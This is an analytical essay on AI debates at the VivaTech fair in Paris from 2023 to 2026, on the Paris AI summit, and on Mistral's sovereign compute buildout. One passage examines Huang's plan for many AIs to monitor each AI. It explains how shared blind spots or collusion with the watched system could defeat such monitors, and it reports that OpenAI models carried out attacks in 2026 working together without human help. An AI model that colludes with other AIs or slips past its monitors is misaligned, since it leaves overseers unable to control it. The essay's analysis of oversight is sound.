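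Public attention is limited, so Gomez had a point about priorities. But how much attention extinction deserves depends on how likely it is, and he made no argument about that in the remarks Mollman quotes. In a survey of 119 chief executives at a Yale meeting that week, 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, and the other 58% said it never could. The survey measured how worried business leaders were, and most of them had no special knowledge of AI.

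Olivier Sichel of Caisse des Dépôts, who had shared a panel with Barrot, had signed the pause letter to give elected politicians time to write rules. He had founded a think tank that campaigned against the power of the large technology companies, and he was surprised to agree with a letter that Musk had also signed. He says in VivaTech's recording that he was persuaded by its statement that unelected technology leaders should not decide the future of AI alone. He compared AI to nuclear power, a great technology with risks that elected governments must protect people from. He also liked the letter's request for public money for safety research, since companies backed by venture capital have to make a profit.

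Sichel's reasons hold up better than the demand for a halt. No company paused, but European politicians agreed on the AI Act nine months after the letter. His position also suited Musk less than it seemed to, because Musk had asked for a referee and Sichel wanted voters, rather than people like Musk, to choose one.

### The 2024 session: income without work

Musk appeared again on 23 May 2024, by video link because he was attending his son's graduation. An audience member asked whether he feared losing his own job to AI. "In a benign scenario probably none of us will have a job," he answered. *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become 'kinda like a hobby'* (Pringle, 2024) reports his prediction that people who wanted to work could do so as a hobby, while AI and robots supplied everything else. He said everyone would receive a "universal high income", which he distinguished from a universal basic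 income.

Musk, who was by then building AI himself, put the chance of this outcome at about 80%. Fox Business' *Elon Musk expects AI will replace all human jobs* quotes him as saying that in the negative scenario "we're in deep trouble". He did not explain how he had arrived at the 80% figure or what the remaining 20% covered.

He also did not say when this would happen or who would pay the income. If robots made everything and a few companies owned the robots, goods would be plentiful, but the money from selling them would go to the owners, and people without jobs would have nothing to spend. To provide a high income for everyone, governments would have to tax the owners, give the public a share in the robots, or own the robots themselves. Each choice would benefit some people and hurt others, and cheaper production does not determine which one a country will make. Some things, such as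 land in central Paris, would stay scarce however many robots there were.

Musk was more interested in whether human life would still have meaning if machines did everything better than people. He suggested that humans might give AI its purpose. In the brain, he said, the cortex, which thinks and plans, is always trying to satisfy the limbic system, the source of instincts and feelings, and AI might serve people in the same way. He offered no reason to expect AI to develop like that by itself.

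Musk also criticised his competitors. *Life on Mars, 'honest' AI, and a job-free future* (Davies, 2024) reports his claim that political correctness is often untrue, so developers who train AI to be politically correct are "programming AI to lie". He had Google's Gemini in mind and said it would "backfire very badly". He said his own chatbot, Grok, would pursue the truth, but admitted it had a lot of catching up to do.

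Part of Musk's warning is sensible. A developer who rewards a model for false but welcome answers is teaching it to deceive, and people need honest answers from a system they may one day find hard to check. But many of the answers called politically correct are not statements of fact. A chatbot that declines to tell a joke about an ethnic group, for example, has not lied. Musk compared training an AI to raising a child with values, and he said that the values of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google concerned him. So the dispute is about whose values a model should have. Mensch was also raising that question in Paris that week, and both men offered their own company's models as the remedy.

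### Huang against Amodei

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, spoke at the fair the day before Musk's video appearance. A crowd with cameras surrounded him when he left the speakers' lounge, according to a news report carried by EMEA Tribune (2024). Anthropic had about $4 billion from Amazon and a reputation for concern about safety.

A year later, Amodei's views were debated at the fair. In May 2025 he had told the news site Axios that half of all entry-level office jobs might disappear within one to five years, and that unemployment might rise to between 10% and 20%. When journalists in Paris asked Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about this on 11 June, he said he disagreed "with almost everything" Amodei said. According to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario* (Nolan, 2025), Huang accused Amodei of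 believing that AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. The Decoder reported that LeCun sided with Huang.

An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei had never claimed this and had asked for national transparency rules that would also bind Anthropic. Amodei was blunter in a podcast that July, saying "I get very angry when people call me a doomer", according to Fortune (2025).

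Huang argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive, which is sometimes true. If AI lets an accounting firm do each audit in half the time, the firm needs as many accountants as before only if it can sell twice as many audits. Demand for the extra work varies between trades, so some could still lose many jobs. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, but he has since softened it and now says that automation may expand people's responsibilities, according to Fortune (2026).

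Huang gave a more original answer on safety, telling Adamson and Chan (2025), in *Nvidia chief calls AI 'the greatest equalizer'*, that "70 or 80 other AIs" would monitor each AI at work and keep it from going wrong. He acknowledged that little such monitoring existed yet but expected it to spread as AI became cheaper, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Rebuts Anthropic CEO’s Dire Prediction of AI Taking Jobs* (2025).

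How well this works depends on whether the supervisors make different mistakes. Suppose there are 70 of them and each misses half of all dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 70 miss the same action is less than one in a billion billion. But supervisors built from similar models may share a blind spot. If that blind spot covers 1% of dangerous actions, all 70 will miss that 1%, and adding 70 more like them would not help. The supervisors might also cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch. The OpenAI models behind the attacks of 2026 worked together without human help. Huang's plan would also require many more of the chips that Nvidia sells.

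Huang also wanted developers to work "in the open" so that more people could check what they were doing. Outsiders can find faults that a company has missed or hidden. But letting outsiders inspect a model, which Anthropic's transparency rules were partly about, is different from releasing it for anyone to copy. Nobody can undo a release if the model proves dangerous.

### LeCun and Musk in 2026

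LeCun returned to the fair in June 2026 with his start-up, AMI Labs, which builds "world models" that learn from images, sound and sensors to predict the results of an action. He told the journalist Steven Levy that people who expected language models to reach superintelligence were "LLM pilled" and hypnotised, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He now had a commercial reason to make this criticism, though he had made it long before he had a rival product.

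He criticized safety advocates most sharply. He accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal and said the idea that only a few could control the technology showed "a big arrogance and superiority complex". He compared language models to the printing press, which the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist, and called anyone who blocked such a means of spreading knowledge "a medieval obscurantist".

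LeCun could point to the US government's suspension, days earlier, of foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports his response as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no". According to Maddyness, he told the main stage that governments were right to want sovereignty in AI, because assistants would soon filter nearly all the information people receive. The suspension gave Europeans a good reason to worry about depending on American models. The comparison with the printing press, made a month before the attack on Hugging Face became public, is a weaker argument because a press cannot act.

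In 2023 Musk had wanted a referee to oversee AI companies, but in an interview published in July 2026 he proposed that the leading companies examine one another's new models for a week or two before release. He said governments should step in only if a company was failing to deal with a known problem, because officials rarely understood the technology well enough to judge. Competitors have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a rival that will soon review their own model. Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which other large developers already shared information about threats.

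On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies "must slow the pace" of making their models more capable. According to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026), he feared that self-improving AI systems would outrun their makers' ability to control them, and he cited the attacks by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day, and Musk replied "Dario is right" (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, 2026). ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was openly divided within days.

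In Paris three years earlier, Musk had said he expected nobody to agree to a pause. Now the heads of two rival companies wanted at least a slowdown, which weakened his old excuse for carrying on. His three-word reply did not commit xAI to anything.

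## From the 2024 fair to the Paris summit and the Nvidia–Mistral deal

Macron also called AI "existential", but for Europe's economy. On 21 May 2024, the eve of that year's fair, he told founders, researchers and EU officials at the Elysée Palace that Europe was in "an existential battle, on which our ability to create wealth will depend". *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024) reports that he named five areas in which Europe had to fight it: talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance.

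Macron's funding promises were vaguer than the year before. He announced a new fund of a "significant" size, a quarter of it from the state, and a Franco-German initiative that he did not describe. One of the few new measures with a stated budget was €10 million for the national digital council to hold debates and "cafés" about AI around the country.

The next day the French government said AI's total share of France 2030 was nearly €2.5 billion. The largest item with a stated amount was €560 million for universities and training. The government also planned calls for projects to bring generative AI into companies and to strengthen French cloud services. Marina Ferrari, the secretary of state for digital affairs, told visitors to the fair that Macron was doubling the AI budget within France 2030. The second phase of the national strategy ended up with less than half of the €2.5 billion. The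 rest presumably covered AI projects that France 2030 funded outside the strategy, but the government gave no breakdown.

In a CNBC interview on the day of the Elysée meeting, Macron called it "insane" that the technology giants all came from China and the United States. He thought Mistral could become a European giant, and he wanted Europe to invest faster and regulate "at the appropriate scale". He defended European privacy law by pointing out that French banks in America obey American rules. Microsoft had just committed €4 billion to France, its largest investment there.

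Ferrari opened the fair on 22 May. In the Dailymotion recording *Opening & Welcome*, she said France wanted both innovation and regulation, but regulation should not "squeeze" innovation. She said she understood people's fear of AI and told them everything would be fine. She also hoped the fair would give the government ideas for an international AI summit in Paris the following February.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

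Britain had started this series of summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with a meeting about the dangers of the most capable models. The United States, China, the EU and more than 20 other countries agreed that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The second summit, in Seoul, took place in the same week as the 2024 fair, and Macron joined it by video from the Elysée on the day of his speech. Its hosts kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion. Sixteen companies, including Mistral and Musk's xAI, promised to publish by the Paris summit how they would measure severe risks and at what level of risk they would stop developing a model.

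Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. The French organisers called theirs the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance.

Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had set out similar priorities at the 2024 fair. According to Albrecht, she wanted above all to make AI understandable and accessible to everyone, including older people who had not grown up with computers. She also called for a public dialogue about bias, lost jobs and disinformation. Governments can act on these problems through schools and labour law, and even countries without a leading AI developer have workers and pupils to protect. But a dialogue about jobs would not fulfil the companies' promise in Seoul to check whether new models were dangerous.

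### The pledges and the declaration

The summit took place at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, co-chaired by Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. In his speech closing the first day, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, from French and foreign companies, much of it for data centres (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). He said this was on the same scale as recent American announcements, adjusted for the size of the two countries. He probably had in mind Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan that OpenAI and its partners had presented in January. The two pledges are comparable relative to population, since the United States has about five times as many people as France, but not relative to the size of the economy, where the gap between the countries is wider.

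Macron offered investors 35 sites and plenty of electricity, three-quarters of it nuclear. He joked that while a friend of his in America was saying "drill, baby, drill", investors in France only had to "plug, baby, plug". France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, an average of about 10 gigawatts, which is enough for seven data-centre campuses of the largest size now planned in the country. He also promised to apply the method used to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral, with one person in charge, a fixed date and shorter procedures.

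He mentioned copyright and child protection, but not the dangers of advanced models. He asked for simpler European rules and left "smart regulation" to the next day's talks between heads of government.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for largely different reasons. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not cover national security in enough depth. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned Europe against excessive regulation.

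Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about security risks and economic disruption. Bouverot had said beforehand that the organisers did not want to discuss only risks, because the opportunities were also real. That is a fair defence of a broad agenda, but it does not explain why the governments in Paris attached no consequences to breaking the promises made in Seoul.

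### Huang, Mensch and Macron on one stage

Four months later Macron came to the fair in person for the first time since 2023. On 11 June 2025 he joined Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Arthur Mensch of Mistral in the Dôme de Paris, for a session that VivaTech (2025) had announced as a discussion of investment, regulation and Europe's fragmented market. That morning Huang had presented a partnership with Mistral to build Mistral Compute, a cloud service with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest "Blackwell" chips, on which customers could train and run AI models. According to Campus France's *VivaTech 2025 fair* (2025), the chips would go into a data centre in the Essonne, south of Paris.

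Mensch said the idea had come from business customers who wanted a European supplier alongside Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to Guichard's AFP report, *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push* (2025), he promised that the service would be "completely independent" and that users would no longer need certain American providers. This was a different kind of business for Mistral, because a company that trains models mostly pays researchers and rents computers, while a cloud company has to buy or borrow the machines, find electricity for them and keep them in use.

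Macron called the deal "historic". *Key Takeaways From Viva Technology 2025* (Schenker, 2025) reports two of Macron's reasons, which were that it would let France and Europe build a real offering of their own at scale and would help preserve European culture and history in AI. He also said Europe had become too dependent on others for what it used. His office estimated that Europe hosted less than 5% of the world's computing power but consumed 20%.

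The deal was large for France but modest by American standards, since xAI was by then running about 200,000 Nvidia chips at its site in Memphis. Huang also promised that Europe's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold within two years, through projects in seven countries.

Huang argued for national AI on the grounds that a country's data contains its people's knowledge and values. "Outsourcing all of your intelligence makes no sense," he said. The argument also suited his business, since countries that build their own AI need chips. According to The American Bazaar (2025), he had also told Macron that Mensch needed the support of the largest French companies. Macron asked which ones and called them.

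Macron also wanted France to manufacture advanced chips, from 2 to 10 nanometres. A smaller number means more transistors on a chip, and very few companies, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, can produce such chips in large numbers. He cited a plan by Thales, Radiall and Taiwan's Foxconn for a plant in France as a step towards this goal, but the three companies were considering a plant that would only assemble and test chips after another factory had made the circuits. A project from 2026 also relies on chips made elsewhere. Foxconn will build Nvidia server systems in the Czech Republic, and the French computer maker Bull will finish them in Angers.

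### How sovereign is Mistral Compute?

A French hospital that uses AI to sort patients' letters could lose the system if it rents an American model from an American cloud company, because the US government can order the supplier to cut off access. If the hospital runs a Mistral model on Mistral Compute, the system keeps working after such an order. The chips are American, but they are already in the Essonne and Nvidia does not operate them. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 came close to such a cutoff, and Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026) described sovereignty as the dominant subject of that month's fair.

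If Washington blocked exports of new chips to Europe, as it has already restricted sales of the best ones to China, the hospital would notice nothing at first. But Mistral could not add capacity or replace old chips with newer ones, and after a few years its service would fall behind. Mistral Compute therefore protects its customers well against a sudden cut-off but does little to protect them from the gradual effects of an export ban.

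La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) defends the word "sovereign" on roughly the grounds that a country does not have to make every transistor itself, as long as it keeps enough capacity and alternatives to be able to choose. On this view, a country that imports chips is much better off if it does not also rent nearly all its computing from foreign companies. Ferrari gave a similar definition at the 2024 fair, saying that Europe should make its own fundamental choices about the technology it uses without closing its doors. By that standard, the cloud service does add a choice, but the chips are the weak point because Mistral has no European supplier of comparable ones.

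A data centre's location in Europe is weak evidence of European control. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) criticises the "sovereignty" label, citing a European Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will operate 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028. Mistral also has American shareholders, Nvidia and Microsoft, and an Emirati investment fund, MGX, is among the owners of the largest campus planned for the company.

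In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. Mistral's position had clearly improved since two years earlier, when it needed access to Microsoft's computers. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft's cloud customers will be able to use Mistral's French data centres, which gives banks and other regulated firms an alternative to infrastructure under American control. But Mistral now depends on an American competitor to pay for part of its expansion.

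Speakers on a panel at the 2025 fair had proposed a different route to sovereignty. Jean-Baptiste Kempf, chief technology officer of the French cloud company Scaleway, argued that Europe would never match American or Chinese spending and could avoid being left behind only through open source, software that anyone may use, study and change. He said Europeans had started Linux and Python, which had both become world standards. Stefano Maffulli, who ran the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the definition of open source, set a demanding standard for AI, saying developers should release a model's weights (the values it has learned), its training code and, where possible, its training data.

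Laurent Solly of Meta presented his company's Llama models as part of this movement. Maffulli replied that Llama's licence stopped Europeans from using it freely. Open Source Initiative's *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty* (2025) describes the exchange, so the account comes from one side of the argument. Maffulli's point still matters for the hospital, because a truly open licence, unlike one with regional limits, ensures that nobody can withdraw a model the hospital has downloaded and that the hospital can move it from one cloud company to another.

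An open-source model still needs computers to run on, though, and Kempf's own company rents out Nvidia chips. The hospital would be safest with an open model and several European clouds to run it on, but it would still be using American hardware.

### What was running by late 2026

Mistral delivered the first stage very quickly compared with the exascale computer that Macron had promised in 2023. According to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the first chips arrived in July 2025, a month after the announcement, and were serving users in February 2026. The first outside customers followed in March. By mid-2026 Nvidia had confirmed that the deployment of 18,000 chips was in operation, though it still described the 44-megawatt data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, in the Essonne, as under construction. Mistral had the advantage of an existing site, which Data Center Map's *Eclairion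 Bruyères-le-Châtel* describes as a campus of ready-made modules run by the French company Eclairion with €160 million from the investment firm Tikehau Capital.

In March 2026 seven banks lent Mistral $830 million for another 13,800 Nvidia chips at the site (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA*). The lenders were Britain's HSBC, Japan's MUFG and five French banks, including the state-owned Bpifrance. The loan comes to about $60,000 per chip, and according to the law firm Linklaters it also covers installation, operation and maintenance. Because it is a "limited recourse" loan, if the project fails the banks' claims are mostly limited to the project's own assets and income. The banks were therefore relying on customers to keep the chips busy before newer ones made them obsolete.

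Later that year Mistral found money from customers and investors:

- In August the chip-equipment maker ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and the shipping group CMA CGM bought several years of computing capacity that did not yet exist, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reported.
- In September the company sold €3 billion of new shares, which LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »* (2026) quotes it as calling the largest such sale by a European technology company. Samsung was among the main investors.

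Mistral aims for 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027 and 1,000 by 2030. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) reports that, besides Bruyères-le-Châtel, it planned a 10-megawatt centre at Les Ulis, also in the Essonne, for the third quarter of 2026. The two sites total 54 megawatts, and Mistral is also preparing a centre in Sweden. Its biggest reservation, 96 megawatts rising to 200, is at a campus that won't open until 2028, so Mistral has to find most of the capacity it still needs for 2027 elsewhere.

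Fluidstack, a cloud company that planned in 2025 to spend about $10 billion on one of the prepared sites in France, in the Somme, has reportedly decided to concentrate on the United States instead.

### The campus at Fouju

The 2028 campus will stand near Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. In May 2025, MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia formed a joint venture to build it, according to École polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). The €50 billion project is worth nearly half the total Macron announced at the summit. The grid operator RTE (2026) has agreed to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029, and the site could eventually draw 1,400. In June 2026, the partners announced a second campus and a goal of 3,000 megawatts across France (Gulf Today, *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW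 across France*, 2026).

Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report, describes a divided village. The mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, expects millions of euros a year in tax for a municipality with a budget of €650,000. He prefers a data centre 2.8 kilometres away to the alternatives, which would have brought more traffic. Opponents point to 613 backup generators that need regular testing and 680 cooling systems that might release long-lasting pollutants. There is no plan yet to reuse all the heat. The backers promise 300 to 500 jobs, or at least €100 million of investment per job.

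The regional environmental authority called the scale "extraordinary" and estimated the campus's power use at about 850 megawatts. AFP's figure of 200,000 French homes for the equivalent demand looks much too low, because 850 megawatts used around the clock comes to 37,000 kilowatt-hours a year for each of those homes, several times what a French household normally uses.

Macron's electricity surplus may not be enough for every project either. *Tout le monde déteste les data centers (et l'IA)* (Celnik, 2026), an article sympathetic to the opponents, reports that France has 80 data-centre projects, which together would consume as much electricity as 18 nuclear reactors produce. A French reactor produces a little over 6 terawatt-hours in an average year, so 18 produce about 110, more than the 90 that France exported. Developers may well abandon some of the projects, as Fluidstack did, and data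 centres rarely run at full power. But demand is concentrated in the Paris region, which already has 64% of the country's data-centre power capacity. The region's planning agency thinks this capacity could grow almost sixfold by 2035.

The procedures moved fairly quickly. *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), published by the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, lists a voluntary consultation in autumn 2025, a public inquiry in spring 2026 and a building permit on 28 August 2026, 15 months after the announcement. Work on the first phase was to begin in September.

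Environmental groups then filed six legal challenges, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), an automated summary of a *Le Monde* article. An opinion piece, Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026), accuses such activists of imposing economic decline through the courts. Jean-François Dupont, who heads the local environmental group FNE 77, told AFP that France does need data centres, "but not monsters like this one".
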